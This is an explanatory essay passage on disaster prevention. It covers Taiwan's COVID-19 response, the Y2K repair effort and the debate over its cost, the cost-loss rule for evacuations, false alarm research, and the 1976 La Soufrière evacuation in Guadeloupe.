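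Linking the records made such concealment harder. The immigration and health insurance agencies combined their data in one day, which let doctors see whether a patient had recently been in China. In February, Taiwan CDC also searched the insurance records for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. It retested 113 of them and found one with COVID-19, who died that evening. Tests on his contacts found three infected relatives. Without the search, doctors might have missed this cluster, as they had missed the laundry worker in 2003.

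The government held 44 million surgical masks in January, fewer than two for each resident. It banned exports, fixed prices, took over the output of local factories and sent soldiers to help on the production lines. From 6 February, adults could buy two masks a week with their health insurance card, on days that depended on the card's last digit. Daily production rose from 2.44 million masks in January to about 10 million by September.

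### The 124 action items

Wang, Ng and Brook made Taiwan's response famous with a short commentary in the medical journal JAMA. They credit the command centre with at least 124 action items between 20 January and 24 February 2020. The list published with the commentary is a dated log of what the government did, not a plan prepared in advance. It has three parts: border control and case finding, resources such as masks, and communication and politics.

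The entries vary greatly in importance. One bans all Chinese nationals, and another announces that Taipei will punish claw machine operators who sell masks. Eighteen only change a travel alert for a city, province or country. The total therefore reflects how busy the government was. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many infections any of the measures prevented.

Some entries corrected oversights. Officials were concentrating on air travel and let passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess go ashore near Taipei on 31 January. The ship turned out to have many infections on board. The government then banned cruise ships, published a list of 50 places the passengers might have visited, and asked people who had been in contact with them to watch for symptoms. None of those people had a confirmed infection after 14 days, which was at least partly luck.

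### Why an ambiguous post was enough

Lin, Wu and Wu give three reasons for Taiwan's caution. China had kept Taiwan out of WHO, so its officials were used to finding things out for themselves. They remembered SARS, and Lo said the word alone was enough to get his attention. They also distrusted China, which had concealed information in 2003, so the assurance that there was no obvious spread between people did little to calm them.

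Distrust happened to lead to the right decision in this case. An agency that always assumes the worst about its neighbour will raise many false alarms, but it can tolerate them when the first response is a temperature check on a few flights.

Memory and suspicion led to early action largely because officials did not need new powers. Airports already had quarantine staff and infrared thermometers, and six days before Taiwan confirmed its first case, the category-five listing gave officials the power to quarantine people. The government relied on existing law for the first eight weeks, until parliament passed a special COVID-19 law, with compensation and heavier penalties, in late February.

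*Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* (2024) finds that Taiwan took one day to impose "any border closure" after China's first reported case, compared with an average of 50 days in 49 other countries and territories. But this counts the inspections of 31 December as a closure. Taiwan did not refuse entry to travellers from Wuhan until 22 January, when it cancelled the permits of 459 tourists, so it was still ahead, but by less than those figures imply.

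### Deaths in 2020 compared with other places

An early forecast from Johns Hopkins University ranked Taiwan second in the world for risk of importing cases. By 30 November 2020, Taiwan had 679 cases and seven deaths, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* (2021), and it had avoided a national lockdown. The table compares official counts, with the larger ones rounded.

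| Place | SARS cases in 2003 | COVID-19 deaths in 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 35 | 0.4 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Singapore | 238 | 29 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | About 900 | 17 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | About 150 | 20 |
| Japan | 0 | About 3,500 | 28 |
| Canada | 251 | About 15,600 | 410 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | More than 70,000 | More than 1,000 |

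Being an island helps a government that controls its borders early, but it does not explain these results. The United Kingdom is also an island state and had the highest death rate in the table. Vietnam has a long land border with China and did almost as well as Taiwan.

Experience of SARS does not fully explain Taiwan's success either. *Enhancing Data Linkage* argues that places with more than 100 SARS cases and a fatality rate above 10% did well against COVID-19. Canada meets both criteria, with 44 SARS deaths in the Toronto area alone, yet its COVID-19 death rate was more than 1,000 times Taiwan's. New Zealand had almost no SARS and did well, though it began later than Taiwan and needed a strict national lockdown in the spring. Taiwan's early start may have helped most by making a lockdown unnecessary.

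Taiwan was also partly lucky, because fewer tourists were arriving from China when the epidemic began. China had stopped issuing permits for individual tourists to visit Taiwan in August 2019. Many people in Taiwan already wore masks in crowded places during the influenza season, and some would have protected themselves without instructions.

The inspections that started on 31 December probably prevented few infections themselves, because they found no confirmed case in nearly three weeks. Border screening had also seemed to work for six weeks in 2003. Since then, Taiwan had added the ability to find a case that got past the border before it spread through a hospital.

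### The outbreaks of 2021 and 2022

In May 2021 the virus began to spread widely in Taiwan. There had been infections among airline crews, many of whom were not yet vaccinated. The government limited restaurants to takeaway and banned wedding banquets and religious gatherings. The death toll reached about 850 by the end of the year.

The powers Taiwan had prepared after SARS were useful for keeping a virus out, but not for obtaining vaccines. Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* that most residents did not get a first dose until after the summer of 2021. The government had trouble buying vaccines, and critics blamed its emphasis on developing one at home. Low case numbers had also made some residents reluctant to get vaccinated.

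In the spring of 2022 the government relaxed its restrictions while the more contagious Omicron variant was spreading. In one week that June, about 1,200 people died of COVID-19. By the end of the year Taiwan had lost its advantage over South Korea and Japan, with 65.8 deaths per 100,000 people since 2020 compared with 61.5 in South Korea and 45.0 in Japan. Hsieh and colleagues blame the vulnerability of elderly people and the lack of a clear plan for lifting restrictions, and they suggest that the early measures delayed the epidemic rather than averting it.

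Delaying infections can still save lives if vaccines arrive in the meantime. Taiwan had recorded about 8.9 million infections and about 15,400 deaths by the end of 2022. Assuming that 0.5% of those infected would have died, the same number of infections in 2020 would have killed about 45,000 people. But South Korea had let in more of the virus and ended with a similar death rate, so an uncontrolled epidemic was not the only alternative. Taiwan still had fewer deaths per person from 2020 through 2022 than the United Kingdom had in 2020 alone.

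### Privacy and quarantine

Officials used mobile phones to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. One couple paid a fine of about $10,000 for going out, and Taipei's city government published the names of three people it could not find. In late February the command centre banned healthcare workers from travelling abroad, but narrowed the ban the next day. Lin, Wu and Wu accept that the response was largely effective and popular, but they object that it may have broken basic principles of the rule of law and that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency.

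Lin, Braund and colleagues, two of whom worked at Taiwan CDC, reply that the data sharing had strict limits. Information went only one way, from immigration and other departments into the insurance database, and nobody outside the health system could see medical records. Wang replies that critics should compare the surveillance with what governments would otherwise have done, such as confining everyone to their homes. This is a strong argument for 2020, when most people in Taiwan could go to work and school as usual, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens to the powers afterwards.

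Quarantine had already raised this problem after SARS. In 2011, eight years after the quarantine at Ho Ping and too late to help the people held there, Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the 2003 measures. It also called for a reasonable limit on how long officials could confine people and a prompt way to appeal.

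## Clear ownership and a fixed deadline: repairing the Year 2000 bug

Anyone who understood the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, knew decades ahead when it would take effect, whereas Taiwan's officials could not have known when the next epidemic would begin. Many computers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would mistake the year for 1900. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault, and the date passed with mostly minor failures. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

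### The fault and the repairs

A program that calculates the age of someone born in 1965 subtracts the year of birth from the current year. With two-digit years, the sum works until the end of the century:

In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

The correct answer in 2000 is 35. The program might stop, reject the record or carry on with the wrong figure, depending on how the rest of its code handled a negative age. Comparisons failed in the same way, so a bank card due to expire in "00" seemed to have expired long ago.

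Two-digit years once made sense because they saved space on punched cards and in expensive computer memory. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s before he ran the US Federal Reserve. Greenspan told Congress that the programmers had never imagined their work would last more than a few years.

The most thorough repair was to store years with four digits, so that the program calculated 2000 − 1965 = 35. But programmers had to change every program, file and database that shared those dates, sometimes across a chain of companies.

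Windowing, a cheaper repair, left two-digit years in the data and added a rule for assigning them to a century. With a cut-off of 20, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. For someone born in 1965, it therefore subtracts 1965 from 2000 and gets the correct age of 35.

This only postponed the failure. In 2020 the same program reads the current year as 1920 and calculates an age of −45. A later cut-off delays the failure longer but misreads more old dates. If a program places two-digit years up to 50 in this century, someone born in 1940 appears to have been born in 2040. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, systems with this cut-off will have problems around 2050. Two linked systems also need the same cut-off, or one may read "30" as 1930 and the other as 2030. Thomas writes that nobody knows how many windowed systems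 are still in use.

Changing the code was usually the easy part. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, found that most of the cost went on searching for faulty dates and testing the repairs, which could introduce new errors. The Union Pacific railroad had 12 million lines of code to convert and expected the work to take 200,000 hours. Many organisations did not know what software they had. Thomas once asked 60 IT directors from one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident of doing so.

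### How the warning reached the boardroom

According to John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005), the bug had circulated as folklore among computer enthusiasts since the 1980s. It also caused some early failures. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. The New York Stock Exchange began repairs at about that time and had finished by late 1996, at a cost of $30 million.

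Most organisations were far behind. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and 8% of organisations had carried out a full audit. The warning had reached most IT managers, who understood it but did not control the budget. In early 1999, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, still described a widespread belief in boardrooms that Y2K was a technical matter that did not need executives' attention.

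Auditors did much to change this. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients asking for proof that essential systems would work in 2000. Without that proof, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business, a problem much harder for a director to ignore than a programmer's memo.

Companies in turn demanded assurances from their suppliers. Visa found that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so it asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while. It later prepared to fine banks every month until their systems worked. The pressure also led to waste, because some suppliers made customers buy upgrades by refusing to certify equipment they knew had no clock.

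The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded listed companies and investment firms that disclosure law covered Y2K, and took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. The financial industry, which Congress examined more closely than any other, became one of the best prepared. But banks depend heavily on dates, so they might have done the work without pressure from regulators or Congress.

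Executives had to consider lawsuits too. Quiggin argues that a company that skipped repairs and then had any breakdown was almost certain to lose in an American court, because jurors have little sympathy for organisations that ignore a known risk. But fear of lawsuits also delayed repairs, because companies worried about being liable for anything they said about their products or test results. In October 1998 Congress limited liability for information about Y2K given in good faith. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they had learned with smaller ones.

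### The US government's programme

*Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a study of lessons from Y2K by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the federal government was slow to begin. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996. From May 1997, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required 24 major departments and agencies to report every quarter on their mission-critical systems, the ones they could not work without.

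OMB passed the results to Congress and sorted the agencies into three tiers. In mid-1998 it told those in the two lower tiers to report monthly. A House subcommittee also published report cards that graded each agency. The Department of Energy said these got senior managers' attention.

*Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (GAO, March 1998) still warned that, at their current pace, agencies would not repair all of their critical systems in time. President Clinton had just created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. Koskinen coordinated the work and dealt with states, industries and other countries, while each agency head was responsible for that agency's repairs. This was clear ownership in the sense used earlier, because agency heads had the duty to act and the power to move staff and money. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which helped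 agencies pay to fix problems they discovered late.

The share of critical systems that agencies reported as ready rose quickly. The figures for 1997 and December 1999 come from GAO, and the other two from a White House progress report.

| Date | Critical systems ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| Mid-1999 | 93% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, was one of the agencies that caught up. In January 1998 it had no central Y2K management, no complete list of critical systems and no schedule. It then set up a strong Y2K office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. When the date changed, a system that warns of dangerous winds failed at eight sites, but technicians restored it at all of them in about two hours.

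GAO credits leadership and regular oversight for much of this success. It relied largely on evidence from officials who had led the work, and it did not check the lessons that agencies submitted. GAO also had a stake in the result, having issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on Y2K. The aviation agency's recovery after it put someone in charge supports GAO's view, but the approaching deadline would have made any agency work faster.

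### What the deadline did

Nobody could postpone the deadline for repairing the Year 2000 bug. In its comments on GAO's study, OMB argued that Y2K, a finite problem with a fixed deadline, was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury also thought the date an advantage because the timing was "known precisely", so firms could plan other ways to keep producing if something failed.

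Managers could work backwards from the fixed deadline. OMB moved its target for having repaired systems in use forward from November 1999 to March 1999, which left nine months to spare, and 13 of the 24 agencies met it. Nobody had to decide, as the scientists at Pinatubo did, whether a precursor was strong enough to justify acting. A permanent repair also had to be made only once, whereas people have to evacuate for every cyclone.

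Knowing the date also made it easy to wait. Programmers had long expected organisations to replace their old systems before 2000. When that did not happen, managers still had other uses for the money. Brown and Campbell explain that a firm in a competitive market could not pass repair costs on to customers unless its rivals were spending as much. Such a firm had a reason to spend only enough to avoid a catastrophe and accept some smaller failures.

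Waiting also turned out to be cheaper. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and a shortage of programmers was expected to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools reduced it to a few cents. Late starters benefited from tools that early starters had paid to develop, but they could not have counted on this. Some organizations that replaced whole systems ran out of time and cut testing short, which led to failures that they rarely described as Y2K problems.

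Many governments also began late. Koskinen said that the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, drew delegates from about 120 countries, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had started a serious national effort.

### What the repairs cost

Organisations had no agreed way of counting Y2K costs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects several estimates, including those of the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC). The Australian figure is an official one that Quiggin cites.

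| Area | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | OMB |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

The Commerce Department's figure comes to about $365 for each US resident. Some of the spending went on new equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway. Quiggin also suspects that the Australian total is too high, because the federal government's programme was more systematic than most yet cost only A$544 million.

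### Whether the spending was necessary

Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the scare before 2000. He accepts that the bug was real and that organisations had to repair their most critical systems. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke, as organisations do with most software faults. He concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

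His main evidence is that countries and organizations that did little to prepare had few problems. Many observers considered Italy the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and the committee's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. American and Australian officials planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but none of those countries had serious disruption. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

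Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and later audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service. He therefore had a professional interest in the repairs, but he had also seen the faults that engineers found. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Chrysler ran the same test at a Michigan plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

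Some faults got through. In Britain, a computer system used in nine hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Staff could not fix the fault when it occurred because they did not know about it until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

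Repairs could also cause failures. Because of a faulty Y2K fix, the Pentagon could not process data from some of its spy satellites for two and a half hours, and it did not fully restore the system until 3 January.

These examples show that some repairs were essential, but not that organisations needed to check everything. The sceptics were largely right about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests a year later suggested 0.001%, or 10 chips in a million rather than 20,000 to 30,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. Kraft still considered the tests important, because a faulty controller could undercook food.

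Italy is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears, because it did not ignore the problem. IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, about half the United States figure of $195. Telephone lines are only a rough measure of how much a country depended on computers, and the United States had also spent heavily in earlier years.

Defenders also argue that Italy and the small firms benefited from other people's repairs, because software companies sent corrected versions of their products to customers everywhere, including those who had not asked for them. Quiggin objects that this explanation does not fit the official claim that every organisation had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy. The spread of repaired software is a good explanation for firms that bought standard programs, but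 not for organisations with old custom software. And while one country could have waited for others to develop the tools, not every country could.

Poor reporting makes it harder to compare countries. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. An embarrassed country could hide a broken payroll system but not a national power cut, so unreported failures do not show that the most alarming forecasts were right.

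Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman who led the House's oversight of Y2K, argued that boards of directors would never have let listed companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars. He considered this independent proof that the money was well spent (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). But managers risked blame for any failure if they approved too little work, and hardly any blame if they approved too much. Brown and Campbell also expected firms with only a few large rivals to copy one another's spending. If they did, their similar decisions were not independent evidence of the danger.

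Quiggin argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. But Brown and Campbell point out that errors before the date change tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which were less likely to be critical, and many of the systems had already been repaired. Even if Quiggin was right, stopping all work in mid-1999 would have saved the United States only about $15 billion of the $100 billion total, assuming spending at the peak rate of $30 billion a year.

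Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat to some extent, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. They disagree mainly about how much of the money was spent on work that could have waited. Settling this would have required comparing the number of failures in similar organisations that did and did not repair the same kinds of system, and nobody seems to have done that. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion programme was a 17-page report with no comparison of costs and benefits.

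The evidence supports the repairs to hospital, payment, defence and other critical systems, but it gives much less support to the campaigns that checked fax machines and microwave ovens. Nobody knows how much of the total went to each.

### The prevention paradox

The prevention paradox is that successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed. People can see the wrecked houses after a cyclone and imagine what would have happened to anyone inside, but after Y2K they saw computers working normally, as they would have if the threat had never existed.

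The paradox does not prove that prevention worked. As Quiggin points out, supporters of a repair programme could credit it for the absence of serious problems whether or not it had made any difference. Y2K is easier to judge than many other cases, such as volcanic eruptions, because engineers could move a clock forward and watch an unrepaired system fail. But they usually tested one system at a time, so they could not tell whether many small failures would have combined into a large one.

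According to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, Clinton said shortly before the end of 1999 that he hoped Y2K would be the old century's "last headache" rather than the new one's first crisis. Many soon remembered it as a hoax. By 6 January 2000, the New Zealand columnist Rankin (2000) was already responding in *Rankin On Thursday* to claims that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money.

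People then used the story to argue against other warnings. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that climate change sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K effort beforehand but began citing it as a false scare within weeks of the date change. The Conversation reports that opponents of vaccination use it in the same way. Quiggin and Thomas both reject the comparison with climate change, although they disagree about Y2K itself. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin contrasts the decades of research on climate change with the almost complete lack of peer-reviewed work on how serious the bug was. He adds that hardly anyone has changed their mind since. Programmers in large organisations remember the Y2K effort as a success, while most other people remember Y2K as a false alarm.

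The institutions created for Y2K did not last either. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the international coordination centre was due to close the next day. In September GAO complained that the government had not kept up the same focused leadership on other computer problems. Bangladesh, Odisha and Taiwan had all built permanent institutions after deadly disasters, but Y2K caused no such disaster.

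Another date problem is due in 2038. Many Unix systems, which run much of the world's critical software, have stored time as a count of seconds since 1970. In 2038 that count will become too large for the space programmers gave it.

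## The cost of acting and the cost of false alarms

Critics and defenders of the Y2K repairs disagree about how much organisations should have spent to remove an uncertain danger. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. The rule applies to anyone who can pay to prevent a loss but does not know whether the harmful event will happen.

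### The cost-loss rule

Let P be the probability of the event, C the cost of protective action and L the loss that the action would prevent. The average expense of each choice is:

Act: C

Do not act: P × L

Acting is cheaper when C is less than P × L, or in other words when

P > C ÷ L

In an invented example, 10,000 people live below a restless volcano. Moving them out for a month costs $2,000 each, or $20 million in total. If the volcano erupts while they are at home, 5% of them, or 500 people, will die. The government is willing to spend $4 million to prevent one death, so 500 deaths count as a loss of $2 billion. The cost-loss ratio is $20 million ÷ $2 billion, or 1%. If scientists put the chance of an eruption that month at 3%, the expected loss from staying is $60 million, three times the cost of leaving. The town should evacuate even though an eruption is unlikely.

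The rule requires a price for a human life. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, inferred one from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from Vesuvius permanently. The offer came to about €8,600 per person to avoid a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption, which implies a value of about €860,000 per life. They rounded this down to €800,000 and estimated that a three-month evacuation would cost €8,000 per person, or 1% of the value of a life. If the evacuation would save one resident in ten from dying in an eruption, the cost-loss ratio is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%, so officials should evacuate once the chance of an eruption exceeds 10%.

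Wild (2023) did a similar calculation for Auckland, a city built on a volcanic field. At New Zealand's official value of NZ$4.46 million per life, a three-month evacuation is worthwhile wherever the chance of a deadly impact exceeds about 0.8%, and a one-month evacuation wherever it exceeds about 0.3%. These thresholds are much lower than the Vesuvius figure mainly because they refer to the chance that an eruption hits a particular place, rather than the chance that one happens at all.

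### Partial protection, slow evacuation and waiting

The simple rule assumes that action prevents the whole loss. Suppose that half of the 500 people who would have died return to feed their animals and are killed. The town still spends $20 million but prevents only $1 billion of losses, so the threshold doubles to 2%. Marzocchi and Woo conclude that the threshold also rises if many residents refuse to leave. This is true when the costs are fixed, such as the cost of hiring buses, but people who stay at home keep working, so part of the cost falls along with the benefit.

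An evacuation can also take longer than the lead time. If a town needs four days to empty at a steady pace and the volcano erupts after one, only a quarter of the people get out, and the probability of eruption needed to justify evacuating rises to 4%. If nobody could get out in time, no probability would justify starting. A slow-moving town therefore has to start while it still has four days, when the signs may be weaker, rather than wait for stronger evidence.

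Marzocchi and Woo suggest putting emergency services on alert and arranging transport while the probability of an eruption is still low. They would also move frail people first, because an eruption would kill a larger share of them, which justifies moving them at a lower probability.

When officials expect a new scientific bulletin tomorrow, whether they should wait for it depends partly on how many more residents the delay would leave behind. Suppose the threat is as likely to fall as to rise. Waiting gives the town a 50% chance of avoiding an unnecessary $20 million evacuation, which saves $10 million on average. But if the threat rises and the delay leaves an extra 5% of residents behind, the town loses 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. The average loss is then $50 million, so evacuating today is better. If the roads are good and the delay would leave only an extra 0.5% behind, the average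 loss is $5 million and waiting is better.

This comparison follows Marzocchi and Woo's formula, which treats any rise in the threat as certain to lead to an eruption and therefore exaggerates the danger of waiting.

### Who pays for a mistake

The official who decides whether to evacuate usually neither pays for the evacuation nor lives below the volcano, but the public may blame that official for a false alarm or for an eruption without warning. If the official expects equal blame for both, the safest course for their career is to wait until an eruption is more likely than not. In the invented town, that means waiting for a probability of 50% instead of 1%.

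Scientists have similar reasons for caution. At Pinatubo, fear of overstating the danger kept most of an alarming video off television. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow may seem too low for a volcanologist to call for an evacuation, but intolerably high to someone who lives in its path.

The cost of leaving also varies by household. Suppose a family of four in the town has crops and animals worth $40,000, which it will lose if nobody tends them. Leaving then costs each member $12,000 instead of $2,000. If they stayed, an eruption would give each of them a 5% chance of dying, and the government values avoiding that risk at $200,000 (5% of $4 million). The family therefore gains from leaving only if the chance of eruption is above 6%. At a 3% chance, the town as a whole gains from evacuating but this family loses, even if it understands and believes the warning.

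Compensating the family for the crops and animals would bring its threshold back down to 1%. Marzocchi and Woo count food rations and allowances as reducing the cost of an evacuation, whereas Wild adds housing support for evacuees to the cost. Wild's method is better for judging whether the public as a whole gains, since taxpayers pay for the support, but Marzocchi and Woo's is better for predicting whether a family will leave.

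### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

An authority that follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms, even with the best possible forecasts. If it evacuates a town each time the chance of an eruption reaches 10%, nine out of ten evacuations will prove unnecessary. This is acceptable only if people keep responding. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the rule so that compliance falls as false alarms become more common, and found that the best threshold for a warning is then higher than the cost-loss ratio. How much higher depends on how strongly people react to false alarms.

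Most of the evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. After accounting for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

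The effect is large, and it is measured in deaths rather than in what people say they would do. But the study had no data on whether people had ignored the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways the analysis did not account for.

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 354 participants became less willing to follow the advice after more false alarms, though the effect was moderate. Warnings worked better when they included the probability of the event.

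Surveys give mixed results. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms and missed events both reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms was related to whether people took protective action, but not to how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling if false alarms affect people's actions by making them distrust warnings.

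*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched their postcodes to five years of warning records. Neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act, and most people believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. However, the average share of false alarms in these counties was almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so few people in places with reliable warnings, the study could easily have missed an effect.

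False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence is too inconsistent to justify withholding every warning that might prove false. Tornado studies may understate the harm false alarms do when people are told to evacuate, because sheltering at home for a few minutes is far less disruptive than leaving for weeks. Officials still acted after the false alarms that preceded the Haicheng earthquake, but some people who stayed at home during Cyclone Sidr said they did so because of an earlier false alarm.

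Repeated faults in a local siren can have a stronger effect. In Carnation, Washington, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found nobody else there, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, which would use up lead time. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit this kind of distrust.

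### La Soufrière, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. Earthquakes beneath it became more frequent from July 1975, and by the following June there were about 45 times as many as usual. The island's officials remembered the deadly 1902 eruption of Mount Pelée on Martinique, another French island in the region. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, report that the French president visited in May 1976 and asked for a "zero risk" policy. Taken literally, this policy would justify an evacuation at any probability of an eruption, whatever the evacuation cost.

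The first explosion came on 8 July. About 25,000 people fled without an order, and nearly all were home two weeks later. Haroun Tazieff, the head of a Paris research institute's volcano observatories, said no magma was involved and a catastrophic eruption was extremely unlikely. Other scientists disagreed. On 10 August the volcanologist John Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50%. Together these give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption, slightly above the threshold that Marzocchi and Woo later calculated for Vesuvius.

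Scientists then reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that magma was close to the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, ordered about 73,000 people to leave. All but about 2,000 had left by nine that evening, and no one was injured. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000, although no evidence supported that much confidence.

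The glass had in fact come from an eruption in about 1530. On 19 September the American laboratory at Los Alamos reported that it had found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion, but scientists went on arguing in public. Officials let people return in stages, at first only to work during the day. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that everyone go home, and the evacuation ended on 15 December. By March 1977 the volcano had produced 26 steam-driven explosions but no new magma, and nobody died.

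Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, called the episode a "still-born" eruption, in which heat and gas from magma drove the explosions but the magma never reached the surface. If they are right, the danger was real even though the evacuation turned out to be unnecessary. A rival explanation is that minerals sealed off groundwater inside the volcano and pressure built up without any change in the magma.

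The 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe cost an estimated $342 million, or about $4,700 per evacuee, not including uninsured belongings or the animals people had left grazing. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, by Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), reports that the evacuation also reinforced an existing plan to move banana exports away from Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, and that the town's economy suffered long afterwards. Many islanders still believe the authorities exaggerated the risk for political reasons.

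Hincks and colleagues estimated in retrospect how likely an eruption had been in 1976. In 2007 they asked seven volcanologists how probable each warning sign would be if magma were rising, then combined the answers with the 1976 observations. For 31 August 1976, this gave a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. The experts admitted they could not fully set aside what scientists had learned since 1976.

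At Tomblin's lower estimate, the evacuation was still defensible, though not clearly worth the money. If a large eruption would have killed a tenth of the evacuees, as Marzocchi and Woo assume for Vesuvius, then with a 12.5% chance of one, the evacuation would save about 900 lives on average (73,000 × 0.1 × 0.125). The cost comes to about $375,000 per life saved, or roughly $2 million in today's money. That is more than the value Marzocchi and Woo use for a life in Italy but less than New Zealand's official value.

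The case for keeping people away was weaker by October, after laboratory tests had found no sign of new magma. Much of the cost came from the length of the evacuation, and the August decision to evacuate would have looked much better if people had returned sooner.

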